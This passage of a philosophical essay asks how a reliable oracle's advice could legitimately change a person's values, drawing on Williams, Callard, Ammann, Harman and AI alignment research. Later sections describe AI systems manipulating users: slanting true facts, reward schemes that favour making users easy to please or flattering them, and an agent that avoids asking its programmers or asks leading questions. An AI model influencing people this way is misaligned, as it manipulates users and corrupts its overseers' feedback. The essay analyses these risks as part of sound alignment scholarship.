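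Williams also mentions people who act because an authority they trust tells them that *some* reason exists, though they don't know what it is. He calls such cases secondary to the basic case, in which a person believes that some definite consideration is a reason. A one-word verdict gives the lawyer only the secondary kind of belief, so she would have to discover for herself what is worth caring about in teaching.

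### "If I were you"

One argument for Williams's view starts from the way people give advice. A friend who says "if I were you, I'd stay in law" is trying to see the decision as the lawyer sees it. The philosopher Kate Manne describes this as *reasoning with* someone, in contrast to managing her. Asarnow (2019), in *Internal Reasons and the Boy Who Cried Wolf*, reconstructs the argument in five steps:

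1. If a person has a reason to do something, it is appropriate to suggest it when thinking in the "if I were you" way.
2. If the suggestion is appropriate in that kind of thinking, she could decide on the action from within her own perspective.
3. What she could decide on from there depends partly on her goals and values.
4. If she could decide on an action from there, it promotes something that her goals and values favour.
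5. So if she has a reason to do something, doing it promotes something that her goals and values favour.

The last step of the argument is to infer that facts about a person's reasons just *are* facts about what promotes her goals and values.

Asarnow thinks the argument fails because a person's perspective contains her factual beliefs as well as her values. In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy has raised so many false alarms that nobody believes him when a wolf comes. Say the villagers think there is a 2% chance of a wolf, the flock is worth 100, and climbing the hill to check is as bad as losing 5. Checking saves 0.02 × 100 = 2 on average, so they would be irrational to go. A bystander who knows about the wolf but has no evidence to show them is in the same position as Owen's family. The villagers can't rationally decide to do what he suggests, even though it would be better if they did, and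 if he keeps insisting, he is browbeating them.

So if Owen has no reason to enlist, the villagers seem to have no reason to check on the sheep. By the same logic, the man who believes the petrol is gin has a reason to drink it. Williams rejects that result, so he needs to explain why an adviser may correct a person's beliefs about wolves and petrol but not her values. Asarnow considers three explanations.

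One argument is that advisers may correct errors, and false beliefs are errors. But Williams and Manne accept that value judgements can be false too. A man who thinks it is fine to abuse his wife is mistaken, although Williams notoriously held that such a man might have no reason to stop.

Another explanation is that someone could show the villagers the wolf, whereas Owen's family have no comparable evidence to show him. This explanation works only if enough evidence would bring every rational person to the truth about the facts, and if evidence never bears directly on values. Asarnow doubts both. A person who is completely certain of a falsehood and updates by Bayes' theorem will stay certain of it whatever she sees, just as a *p* of zero stays at zero in the formula for updating on the oracle's yes. Most current theories of value judgements also allow evidence to change those judgements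 directly.

The remaining explanation is that a person's values, but not her factual beliefs, make her who she is. That is implausible for a man who thinks of himself as a child's father and falsely believes he is the biological parent.

The fable also suggests that an oracle differs from a bystander because its record makes its word good evidence. The villagers ignored the boy because his word was worthless. If he had the oracle's record, his cry would be good evidence of a wolf, and they would be rational to run up the hill. If evidence can also bear on values, a tested oracle can make it rational for the lawyer to change her mind about what is worth doing, as well as about how to get what she already wants. Asarnow has shown only that this argument against external reasons depends on controversial assumptions, not that such reasons exist. An oracle that said "you have a reason to teach,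 though nothing you care about leads there" might be wrong, but Williams would need another argument to prove it.

### Three ways to use the verdict

Even if it is rational for the lawyer to revise her values, she needs a way to do it. She could replace the old value with the oracle's answer, weigh the answer as strong evidence alongside her other beliefs, or ask for reasons and change her values only where she comes to understand those reasons. To see how these options differ, suppose she can't yet understand the main reason teaching is better for her, just as a young child can't understand why adults enjoy sitting and talking after dinner.

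To overwrite a value, someone would need something like a pill that makes people love whatever they write on the label. If she writes "teaching" and swallows it, she will want to go to a school. The pill's great advantage is that she never needs to know the oracle's reasons, so it works however obscure they are.

She can't work out what to value from the oracle's verdict that teaching is better than law, because very different values are compatible with it. She might prefer teaching because she loves children, history or long holidays, or because she dislikes lawyers. Suppose she has five careers in mind. They can be ranked in 120 orders, and teaching comes above law in half of them, so the verdict leaves 60. Six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 64 orders, so she would need at least seven, including this one, to be sure of the whole ranking. Even then she would know only which careers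 to prefer, not what to like about them, and she would teach very differently if she loved the pupils than if she loved the holidays.

Overwriting also makes mistakes hard to correct. Suppose the oracle misheard the lawyer's question and should have answered bookbinding instead of teaching. If she only believed the answer, she could change her mind. After the pill, she would love teaching whatever the oracle said next, and would have little desire to learn of the mistake.

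If she weighs the verdict instead, she uses the method of reflective equilibrium. She adds "teaching is better for me" to her other judgements, now with great confidence, and considers which of the others she has to revise. For instance, she has always thought that winning is what makes her work worthwhile. That is hard to reconcile with the verdict, since teaching doesn't involve winning. She recalls her best days in court and decides that what she enjoyed was the moment when a jury understood her point. If so, she was wrong about what she valued in law, and teaching offers many moments like that.

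Her desires can change in this process as well as her opinions. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, still holds that people can criticize even their desires for things they want for their own sake. A set of desires, like a set of beliefs, can be more or less general, unified and coherent. If the lawyer likes explaining things to clients, trainees and her nephew, a single desire to help people understand things would unify these desires and extend to pupils. Smith also reinterprets Williams's point about imagination as a requirement of coherence. If the lawyer is pleased when she vividly imagines a class grasping something, but has no tendency to act to bring it about, her feelings and motives don't fit together.

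Coherence alone won't always lead her to teaching, because a person's desires can be coherent and still leave no place for it. Smith saw this problem in his 1994 book and proposed that the desires that count are those on which everyone would converge if their desires were immune to criticism. He now thinks the book was wrong about what makes desires open to criticism, and he tries to base a better account on what it is to be an agent.

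Weighing preserves more of the lawyer than overwriting does. Whatever she ends up valuing will connect with things she valued before, and she can keep a conviction strong enough to outweigh the oracle, such as her certainty that she shouldn't live in a cellar. But if she can't grasp the real reason teaching is better, she may make up a familiar one that fits the verdict, such as the holidays. She would then choose a school with short terms and dull classes. To test her explanation, she can ask the oracle whether teaching would still be better with only two weeks off a year. If it would, the holidays aren't the main reason.

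The cautious course is for a person to change her values only when she understands why, so she needs an oracle that also gives reasons. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai 2024), a paper on artificial moral advisers, compares telling someone that it is raining with pointing to the window. A person who looks for herself can learn even from someone who doesn't know he is right. In one of the paper's examples, a biologist's colleague greets her with his usual joke that she has messed up her statistics. She thinks back over her draft and realizes that she has.

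If the lawyer sees that teaching suits her because she likes people to think for themselves, she can choose a school and decide whether to lecture or ask questions without going back to the oracle. Landes and colleagues worry about what they call decoupling, in which people who have only followed a machine's advice are no better than before once the machine stops working. But if the lawyer has understood the oracle's reasons, she loses very little even if it breaks down the next day.

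But by assumption she can't understand the main reason, so under this rule her values don't change and she stays in law. Waiting to understand therefore does the most harm on the questions where the oracle knows most that she doesn't. She would have a duller life, while the slave trader who consulted a good oracle in 1750 would have kept people enslaved until he understood why it was wrong.

He doesn't have to use the same rule for everything. He could stop trading because the verdict changes the probabilities, but not expect himself to care until he understands. The lawyer could similarly treat the verdict as evidence when she decides what to believe and what to try, without trying to force herself to love teaching. Only overwriting would make her love it on demand, and she doesn't have the pill she would need for that.

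### What a conversation adds

An oracle that can talk may be able to help her understand more. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Charles Taylor describes how people reason with someone who disagrees with them about values. They start from what the other person is already committed to, and show him that he has been confused about it or unwilling to face it. Taylor calls this *ad hominem* argument, though he doesn't mean personal abuse. He contrasts it with the apodeictic model, in which proving someone wrong about a moral question requires principles that he can't help accepting and that are enough to refute him. Many people think moral argument has to work this way, and since nobody can produce such principles for the deepest disagreements, they conclude that reason is powerless there.

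Taylor points out that even the Nazis didn't openly reject the ban on killing people. They claimed that their victims weren't really human, or had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger. These excuses were absurd, but Taylor thinks the Nazis' need for them shows that there are limits to what people can clearly and wholeheartedly believe. An opponent can attack the excuses on grounds that both sides accept. So changing someone's moral view by reasoning always makes them clearer about themselves.

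An oracle that reasoned this way would look for the routes that Williams requires, from what the lawyer cares about to what is better. It might ask her why she still remembers a trainee from nine years ago, rather than announce that teaching is worthwhile. Taylor grants that arguments can't make a person accept an ultimate end that he really rejects. But he thinks it is a mistake to suspect that anyone who starts from people's existing commitments will only ever confirm them.

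To show that one view is better than another, Taylor borrows an idea from Alasdair MacIntyre's work on science. Galileo and the Aristotelians disagreed about physics and about what counted as a test of it, so no neutral standard could settle the matter. Yet people can tell a convincing story in which the move from Aristotle to Galileo was a gain in understanding, and nobody can tell an equally convincing story about the reverse move. Taylor thinks people can sometimes judge changes in values by the same asymmetry.

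The lawyer could apply this after a year in a school. She might say she used to think she loved winning, but now sees that she loved getting people to understand, which explains why some of her victories left her flat. If a teacher who had moved into law could tell an equally good story about discovering that she had only ever wanted to win, the lawyer's story doesn't show that teaching is the better career. It may still show that she understands herself better. A relativist could object that good stories are easy to come up with, and that converts to almost anything say they used to be blind. The lawyer's story is more credible if it explains something that puzzled her before she changed, such as why those victories left her flat, and if her old colleagues remember this too.

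This test comes too late to help her decide, so she also needs the oracle's verdict. The verdict gives her a reason to begin the year, during which she may gain the understanding that the verdict didn't provide.

In a conversation, she can also correct the oracle's beliefs about her. Even if its verdicts are reliable, an explanation may rest on something false about her. Suppose it tells her that she would enjoy having an audience, and she answers that she has felt sick before every trial for fifteen years. The oracle may have to withdraw the explanation even if "teach" is still the right answer. People can be ignorant of their own motives, as Williams points out, but she knows things about herself that an adviser would find difficult to learn in any other way. And if the more radical subjectivists are right that her decisions about what to stand for help determine what is better for her,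 some of her replies may also change the facts the oracle has to report. She might do this by saying that she refuses to be someone who abandons her clients.

The oracle's reputation could get in the way of all this. Landes and colleagues want artificial advisers to ask open questions, such as "why might you choose the vegan pizza over the steak?", so that users think for themselves. They note that a question can also work as an order, as when an adviser asks whether someone is *sure* she wants the steak. If an oracle that is never wrong asks the lawyer whether she is sure about staying in law, she will take the question as a verdict. She might think best with an adviser whom she takes seriously but doesn't trust enough to obey.

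### Glad either way

People can't understand some goods before experiencing them, however well the oracle explains them. L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative, and her examples include emigrating, going to war and becoming a parent.

The oracle might naturally tell the lawyer that she will be glad she taught. But she may be like the dentist and the pianist in Bloom and Paul, each of whom is glad not to be the other. She could learn that she would be glad to have become a teacher and equally glad to have stayed in law. Both answers could be true without helping her choose.

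The oracle's verdict doesn't have this problem, because it is a comparison of the two lives and not merely a forecast of how she will feel about one of them. She still doesn't learn from it what teaching is like, and imagining something vividly is one of the main ways people come to want it. If she can't imagine the life, deliberation may not give her a direct desire for it until she starts living it. Until then she has to rely on her general wish for whatever is better.

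### Learning to care

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), studies people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet have. Someone who signs up for a music appreciation class may want to love classical music, even though it bores her now. She can't say exactly what is good about it, since people learn that by coming to love it. But she has a vague idea that it is good in some way, and she knows that her idea is inadequate. Callard calls reasons like hers *proleptic*, meaning that they anticipate a value the person will grasp properly only later.

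Someone who attends the class because her doctor prescribed music for her nerves would happily take a tablet instead, but Callard's student would feel cheated by any substitute. If the student catches herself listening only for the grade, she thinks she is doing it badly.

The lawyer could begin like the patient and become more like the student. At first she sits in on lessons because the oracle said "teach". Then a boy who rarely speaks asks a good question, and she wants to know whether he will ask another. She still couldn't explain why teaching is better than law, but she now has her own reason for coming back, which she would have even if the oracle withdrew its answer.

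Williams thought that other people can help bring about such a change by treating someone as if she already had the reason. In *Properly Proleptic Blame*, Bagley discusses how this works with blame, where a person may be able to respond to a demand only because somebody makes it. He notes that sound deliberation can often lead the same person to different conclusions, so it is indeterminate how far some consideration is already a reason for her. A head teacher who tells the lawyer "you can't leave now, that boy has just started talking" may be exaggerating how much the lawyer cares, and the lawyer may start to care more because of it.

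An oracle that only says what is true is at a disadvantage here, because it can't tell her that she cares about the boy until she does. But it can assure her that there is something in teaching for her to find. Callard's student has no such assurance, so after a dull month she can't tell whether she has failed to hear what is good in the music or whether there is nothing in it for her to hear. The lawyer would know that the fault wasn't in teaching, which might keep her in the classroom through a bad winter. It might also make her a worse judge of her progress, since someone who knows she ought to enjoy something can easily persuade herself that she does.

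## When is the change in values legitimate?

Suppose the lawyer comes to love teaching, and the oracle was right that it is the better life for her. Then she learns that a colleague had slipped her the pill that makes people love whatever is written on the label. Her new values are better for her, and she may not want the old ones back. But she still has a complaint against her colleague, as a patient has against a surgeon who operated successfully without asking.

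Values can also get worse through an acceptable process. A man reads about investing, talks it over with friends, tries it cautiously, and ends up caring about money more than is good for him. His values have become worse, although nobody interfered with him. Whether a change is for the better is therefore separate from whether it came about in an acceptable way.

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann calls a change in values legitimate if it came about acceptably, whatever the new values are. She takes the word from political philosophy. She focuses on the process partly because it is hard to tell whether new values are better when the standard for judging them has changed too. A reliable oracle removes that difficulty, but the lawyer's complaint against her colleague remains.

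Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that the music has value he can't yet hear. He spends weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, until he loves jazz as much as the friend who first took him does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, so the love of jazz can't be what is wrong in Elsa's case.

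Ammann thinks the main difference is self-determination. Daniel listened for a reason of his own and could have stopped at any time. Elsa may have freely chosen to go to the first few meetings, but then the cult's methods left her little power to slow, stop or redirect what was happening to her. In a third case, a recommender system shows Finley one jazz video after another until Finley is obsessed. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Finley never set out to learn about jazz, and the company's interest is commercial, but recommending videos is much milder than what the cult did.

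One of Ammann's readers objected that a change in values can be like a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might approve of the change both now and after full reflection, yet be unable to interrupt it once it has begun. Ammann sees the appeal of this objection, but replies that nobody knows what the fully reflective self would approve, and that there may be several such selves. She accepts that her standard has drawbacks. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out. Forbidding this seems right, because the button would change people who never agreed to it, but the standard seems too strict about the bridge if the traveller chose to cross.

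Ammann also thinks that preventing a legitimate change in values is a harm. A society that arbitrarily stopped people from taking up new pursuits would be oppressive even if it left their present values alone. She cites John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, and so should protect their ability to change their minds. A machine can do this kind of harm without forbidding anything. Ammann imagines George, whose AI assistant suggests hobbies that fit the values he already has, so he never comes across anything that might change him. She also draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of how people who express their values as scores stop noticing what the scores leave out. A student who thinks only about her grades may not notice that she is losing her curiosity. An oracle designed never to affect anyone's values could therefore do harm.

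### Five ways to come to love teaching

Consider five people who all end up loving teaching:

- **Schooling.** A girl's teachers make her help younger pupils with their reading. She resents it at first, but ten years later she loves it.
- **A cult.** A cult venerates teaching and treats its members as Elsa's cult treated her.
- **A pill.** A woman buys the pill for herself and takes it.
- **An oracle that argues.** It gives its listener the reasons on both sides and answers her objections.
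- **An oracle that selects.** It says only true things, but it chooses the ones that will make its listener love teaching.

A good standard should presumably allow the schooling and the arguing oracle, and forbid the cult. Here is how five possible standards judge the cases:

| | Approval beforehand | Approval afterwards | Approval by an informed self | Responsiveness to reasons | Reversibility |
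|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | No, she is too young | Yes | Probably | In part | In part |
| Cult | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pill | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No | Only if she would want to reverse it |
| Oracle that argues | Yes, unless she objects to where it will lead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oracle that selects | Only if she doesn't know about the selection | Yes | Only if the omitted facts would not change her mind | It seems so to her | Yes, if she has other sources |

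### When the earlier and later selves disagree

Before the lawyer talks to the oracle, she rates law 8 out of 10 and teaching 5. After the talk, she would rate law 3 and teaching 9, and she would change careers. That change would leave her 3 points worse off by her earlier ratings (from 8 to 5) but 6 points better off by her later ones (from 3 to 9), so whether she should have the talk depends on which ratings are used.

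One could allow the talk only if both selves agree to it. Then she stays in law, but this doesn't show that law is better, because the rule protects whatever values a person has first. If she had started as a teacher with the later ratings, the same rule would have kept her from a talk that led back to law.

Averaging gives a different answer. Teaching gets (5 + 9)/2 = 7 and law gets (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5, so the talk should go ahead. This assumes that a point means the same to both selves, and a strong enough pill can skew the average. Suppose she rates life in a cellar at 0 today, but after taking a pill she would rate it 10 and law 1. The cellar then averages 5 and law 4.5, so by this rule she should take the pill and move in.

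Approval beforehand is more attractive if the lawyer is asked to approve the process rather than its result. People often agree to hear an argument wherever it leads, and she would probably have agreed to the talk if nobody had shown her the later ratings. Whether she should refuse after seeing them depends on what her 5 for teaching means. If it is her opinion of how good teaching would be for her, learning that a fair discussion would change it gives her a reason to have the discussion. But if it only records what she likes, the discussion would change her tastes, and she may reasonably want to keep them.

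Requiring people to approve a change in their values beforehand would rule out most of the changes that happen in childhood, since no six-year-old has approved of becoming the adult her school will make of her. Requiring approval afterwards handles schooling much better, but it also allows changes caused by a cult or a pill. A pill that made the lawyer love any life, even life in the cellar, would easily meet this requirement.

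Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) shows that a person's later approval of a choice can mislead even when nobody has drugged or deceived her. Harman reasons well when she decides to work on a paper instead of going to a film because she will be glad tomorrow that she did. A fourteen-year-old can also predict that if she has a child now, she will love it and be glad she had it, but she should not conclude that she ought to have one now.

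Harman thinks the young mother's later gladness is perfectly reasonable. The mother loves this particular child, who would not have existed if she had waited, and she can prefer things as they are while admitting that it would have been better to wait. Harman also describes two cases in which later gladness would be a mistake. In one, a drug makes people happy with terrible choices, and in the other, an expedition produces misleading evidence of a great discovery.

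Harman therefore rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It says that if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and expects to be no worse informed or worse at judging by then, she should have that preference now. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, since they always aim at the truth. But what it is reasonable to prefer changes with whom one loves. (Her other main example, about whether parents should give a deaf baby a cochlear implant, is more contested because many deaf people deny that hearing would have made their lives better.)

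How glad someone would be is no better as a guide. Harman imagines a mother of four who is only just managing. A fifth child would leave the whole family worse off, but she would be gladder to have had the child than she would ever be to have stopped at four. So the lawyer can't settle the matter by noting that her later self would rate teaching a 9, while her present self rates law only an 8.

Harman still thinks gladness is usually good evidence that a choice was right. It stops being good evidence when it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from attachment to someone, or when the person can no longer identify with who she would otherwise have been. After a year in a school, the lawyer will probably be attached to pupils she would otherwise never have met, and may find it hard to imagine herself as a litigator. Her gladness could be sincere and reasonable without showing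 that teaching was better. And if the oracle has already told her that teaching is better, her gladness adds little evidence of that and doesn't show whether her values changed in an acceptable way.

### Reasons, and a way back

An informed self would know how the change took place, including the drugs in the cult's tea and the facts the selective oracle left out, so she could object to things the grateful convert never noticed. But this test has the same problem as ideal selves, since an informed self who developed from the earlier ratings might forbid a change that one who developed from the later ratings would commend. The informed self may also care too much about the result. If teaching is much better for the lawyer, her informed self might be glad that her colleague gave her the pill and no longer have a complaint against him.

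The process that changes a person's values is responsive to reasons if different reasons would have led the person to different values. The arguing oracle passes this test because the lawyer would have stayed in law if she had found a good reply, while the pill fails because it would have worked just as well with "cellar" on the label. Schooling gets a mixed result, because children acquire many values by habit before they can assess reasons, though a good school also teaches them to question what it taught them.

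Researchers have begun to use rules of this kind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can disempower their users, includes instructions for deciding whether a conversation has distorted someone's values. The instructions don't count it as distortion if the chatbot helps a person put values she already held into words, or if correcting a factual misunderstanding naturally leads her to adjust her values. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that an AI should sometimes follow a person's later moral preferences, if they changed because she had thought through all the information presented to her.

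Cases like Daniel's are less clear, because he could not have understood at the start what is good about jazz. But he responded to reasons as he went along. He might have decided at any of those concerts that he was wrong about jazz and given up, whereas Elsa's cult would not have accepted boredom as a reason to leave.

The last standard is reversibility. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) includes it among the requirements for AI that shapes people's preferences, along with reflective endorsement, disclosure and the ability to contest what the system does. These requirements become stricter as the system's influence grows. Taken literally, reversibility is too demanding, because it would rule out learning to read, which no one can undo. It can also be too easy to satisfy. The pill might come with an antidote that works, but a woman who now loves teaching has no wish to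 take it. Ammann's version is better. It requires that people be able to slow, stop or redirect a change while it is happening, and that they keep enough of their own judgement to know whether they want to.

The woman who bought her own pill fails the condition about reasons and has no useful way back, but she approved the change beforehand and nobody else controlled it. She may have been reckless, especially if she misheard the oracle, but she has no one else to blame. The colleague who used the same pill did something much worse, because people may take risks with their own values that others may not take for them. An oracle should therefore meet stricter conditions for changing someone's values than that person would have to meet to change them herself.

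### Eight formal standards

Computer scientists have turned some of these standards into formulas. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a machine whose actions can change both the world and how a person rates it, and they compare eight possible objectives for the machine. The table applies these objectives to the lawyer, assuming that the talk takes hardly any time and that her ratings would stay the same without it.

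| Objective | Whose ratings count | Does it favour the talk? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each moment, those of the self she is then | Yes, 9 against 8 | It rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those of her last self, about everything | Yes, 9 against 8 | It ignores every earlier self's objections to manipulation |
| Initial reward | Those of her first self | No, 5 against 8 | It can lock in her first values, or make her later selves miserable |
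| Natural shifts reward | Those of the selves she would have become without the machine | No | It can't help her improve on how she would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each self, but the machine may not alter how her values develop | No | It often allows the machine to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those of her present self, about the next step only | Only if she enjoys the talk itself | Quick manipulation such as clickbait still pays, and the machine can't plan |
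| Privileged reward | Those of one self, chosen as the correct one | It depends on the self | Someone has to choose the self |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self, each of whom must do at least as well as if the machine did nothing | No | Often only inaction passes |

Carroll and colleagues illustrate real-time reward with Bob, whom a machine can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first conspiracy video, which counts as −100, but it changes him, and each later video counts as +100. The total is positive from the third video on, so under real-time reward the machine should keep showing them. The lawyer's talk works the same way if she first has to spend a year training. She rates that year 5, when she would have rated a year of law 8, and each year of teaching afterwards gains her one point over law. The talk therefore raises her total if she teaches for more than three years.

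Counting only the first self's ratings can keep people in lives they want to leave, though it might seem to protect them from being changed. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. If he became one, he would hate it. A machine that follows his first ratings will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then wants to stop.

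In the table, the lawyer's ratings are 8 and 5 before the change and 3 and 9 after it, whether she talked to an oracle that argues or joined a cult. Any rule that uses only those four numbers has to treat the oracle and the cult alike. Carroll and colleagues make a related point about Bob, that a different story with exactly the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. To distinguish such cases, a formula must also take account of how the change came about.

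They conclude that designers must either build machines so cautious that they may do nothing or make difficult judgements about which influences are acceptable. They are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without an agreed theory of how to help someone who is changing.

More recent work does put part of the process into the formula. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) lets a machine pursue people's well-being, but only within limits. The machine should not set a person's short-term wants against her deeper commitments or increase her factual errors, and it may shift her preferences only so far and so fast. Her final self should endorse how things went. When the machine is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

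The pill can easily produce final endorsement, so the limits on influence have to rule it out. The lawyer's rating of law falls by 5 and her rating of teaching rises by 4, a total shift of 9 points. If the limit were 3 points a year, the talk would have to last three years. A patient cult could also meet that limit. A cap on the total shift would stop the cult, but it would also stop the best teacher she ever had. Kanwal and Tran measure the shift against what would have happened otherwise, and they suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor rather than no influence at all. Choosing the comparison requires a judgement about which influences are acceptable, and they acknowledge that their framework depends on such judgements.

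### True facts, chosen for effect

An oracle that tells only the truth can still mislead someone by selecting which facts to share, so requiring it to be truthful is not enough. Suppose the lawyer gives odds of 1:3 (a probability of 25%) that teaching is better for her. Of twenty relevant facts, ten would each double the odds in favour of teaching and ten would each halve them. If she heard all twenty, her odds would still be 1:3. If the oracle tells her only six of the favourable ones, her odds become 64:3, and she is about 96% confident that teaching is better for her.

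She reasoned correctly from the facts she heard, but she treated them as a fair sample. If she had known that the oracle would pick six facts in favour of teaching, and that it could have found six whether or not teaching was better, hearing them should have left her at 1:3. Disclosure matters because it would have given her this knowledge. The process as a whole fails the test of responsiveness to reasons, even though she responded to real ones, because the oracle would have found something to persuade her whatever the balance of the facts.

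Every adviser has to select facts, because no one has time to hear them all. A fair adviser tries to leave the listener with roughly the beliefs she would have if she had heard everything. The hard case is an oracle that knows teaching is better and selects facts to lead her to that conclusion. The oracle doesn't need to do this, because if its error rate is 1%, simply answering "teach" raises her confidence that teaching is better from 25% to about 97%. That is a larger change than the slanted facts produced, and she knows what kind of evidence she has been given.

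The oracle can't easily make her *care* about teaching by giving a verdict, but it might still do so by slanting its facts. It could describe the face of a child who has just learned to read, and never mention marking essays at midnight. Kanwal and Tran's limit on factual errors would forbid this if she came to underestimate the marking. But even if she knows how much marking there is and all her beliefs are accurate, the oracle could steer her by talking about the child's face so often that she thinks of little else. A fortnight in a school would be a better way to find out whether she could care about teaching, because she would experience the marking as well as seeing the child's face.

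### Better beliefs, the same values

In *Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong suggested a way to make an oracle safe. The oracle would try to make people's beliefs about a question as accurate as possible while leaving their values fixed, or nearly so. Such an oracle could not use the pill and would have no reason to slant the facts. He suspected the difficulty would be telling beliefs and values apart.

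The lawyer's 5 for teaching shows why this is difficult. If she rates it low because she thinks every classroom is chaotic, learning otherwise might raise her rating without changing anything she fundamentally wants, as opening the boxes would for Fred. But if she rates it low because she doesn't care whether children learn, raising it to a 9 would mean she had acquired a new value. Both are probably partly true, and she may not know how much each contributes. An oracle that had to keep her ratings fixed couldn't tell her that most classrooms are calm. If it had to keep only her deepest values fixed, it would need to know what they were.

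In the discussion of his proposal, Armstrong said that human values occupy such a small part of all possible values that one can treat them as nearly fixed compared with the changes an AI might cause. Treating them this way may help stop an oracle from making people love paperclips, but it doesn't help the lawyer much, because lawyers' and teachers' values both lie well within the human range. Another participant doubted that the brain contains anything like a function that assigns a number to each state of the world. The reply was that people have fairly stable preferences and can weigh them against probabilities, so talk of values is approximately right. The lawyer's ratings are approximate in the same way.

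Even if the oracle could keep her values fixed, it probably should not. Daniel's values changed, and by Ammann's standard, an oracle that prevented this would have harmed him.

### An adviser scored by the values it shapes

Suppose the company that runs the oracle trains it to get high satisfaction scores from users a year after it answers them. It scores 8 if it leaves the lawyer in law and 9 if it talks her into teaching. It would score 10 if it could make her love living in a cellar. The oracle gets its best scores by making people easy to please, so training would favour answers that do this, even if nobody intended it. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate finished answers, is similar to their final-reward objective and may help to explain why chatbots flatter their users.

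Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, found the same problem in machines that learn their values from people. He imagines an agent that assigns equal probability to baking cakes being right and to killing people being right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers first. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it counts as 3 × ½ = 1.5 because it gives killing only a 50% chance of being right. If it can predict that the programmers would say "cake", it won't ask, because asking would lead it to bake one cake, which it would then count as only 1. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have had a strong incentive to ask.

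An agent like this could also influence the answers it gets. Armstrong mentions asking particular people, asking them when they are tired, using ambiguous or leading questions, and choosing hypothetical cases that produce the desired response. An oracle could use most of these methods too, for example when questioning a lawyer at the end of a long day.

One of his remedies is a rule that he calls conservation of expected ethics. No action of the agent's should change, on average, how likely it expects to think each set of values is to be the correct one. Good evidence already works this way. If the lawyer is 30% confident that teaching is better, a fair discussion might raise this to 90% or lower it to 10%, but she should expect the rise with a probability of only one in four, since ¼ × 90% + ¾ × 10% = 30%. If she is sure in advance that the talk will take her to 90%, then either she should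 be at 90% already or something other than evidence will move her. (Armstrong shows that the rule must also hold given any particular fact, or the agent can still gain by avoiding some answers.)

Armstrong's rule is close to the principle that Harman rejects, but it is about opinions on which values are correct, while Harman's objection is about preferences. The lawyer can apply the rule to the oracle's arguments, but not to her growing affection for a class, because a person can reasonably predict that she will become fond of people she hasn't met.

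Another remedy is to make the agent indifferent to changes in its values. When its values change, it loses the score it expects under the new ones and gains the score it would have expected under the old ones. If we adapt this to the oracle, it gets 9 for the lawyer's satisfaction as a teacher, loses that 9, and gains the 8 it would have had if she had stayed in law. Its score is 8 either way, so it gains nothing by steering her, but it also gains nothing by helping her make a legitimate change. Armstrong also wants his agent to resist illegitimate changes to its own values, so its designers would still have to decide which changes are illegitimate.

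*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) later defined two properties that would prevent this kind of steering. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't push it towards goals that are easier to achieve. It is *uninfluenceable* if it works by learning facts about the agent's environment. The paper proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the range of possible environments is large enough.

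A conversation about the lawyer's future could be uninfluenceable in this sense if there were already a fact about which career is better for her. But if she partly settles the matter by deciding what to stand for, as the more radical subjectivists think, the oracle can help create the fact it is supposed to report. Her later agreement would then be a poor way to score the oracle. It would be safer to use things she can check and the oracle can't change, such as whether it told her the truth about the marking.

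## Does advice change what people value, and does it help them?

Nobody has built a reliable oracle to test, but researchers have studied how people respond to advice from doctors, chatbots and coin flips. These studies can show whether people tend to follow advice, whether their values change when they do, and whether they are better off afterwards, though most measure only one of these. They can't show whether a reliable oracle's advice would be good for the lawyer.

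### Advice about one's own life

In *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt studied people who couldn't decide whether to quit a job, leave a partner or make some other change. They tossed a virtual coin on a website, where heads meant making the change and tails meant leaving things as they were. Visitors tossed the coin more than 20,000 times, and Levitt surveyed them two months and six months later. People who got heads were about 25% more likely to report having made the change. When the decision was important, they were also happier after six months than people who got tails.

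Chance decides who gets heads, so the heads and tails groups are alike on average before the toss. A survey comparing people who quit with people who stayed would show much less, since the quitters might be happier only because they already had better offers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50% of the heads group and 40% of the tails group quit, and the heads group ends up 0.2 points happier on a ten-point scale. The coin changed the decision of one person in ten. If it affected happiness only through those decisions, quitting made those people 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 points happier on average.

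Levitt's participants volunteered, and they reported their own decisions and happiness. Many didn't answer the later surveys, and people whose change had gone badly may have been less willing to reply. The result also applies only to people undecided enough to toss a coin. A happiness score doesn't show whether someone came to care about her new life or was just relieved to have left the old one.

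The coin gave a verdict without reasons, as the oracle does, and some people acted on it even though they knew it was random. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, suggest that people can recognize moral experts partly by how well the people who took their advice are doing. By that test, an adviser who knew nothing about the visitors to Levitt's website could have gained an undeserved reputation by telling them all to make the change they were considering, since many who did so would have been happy.

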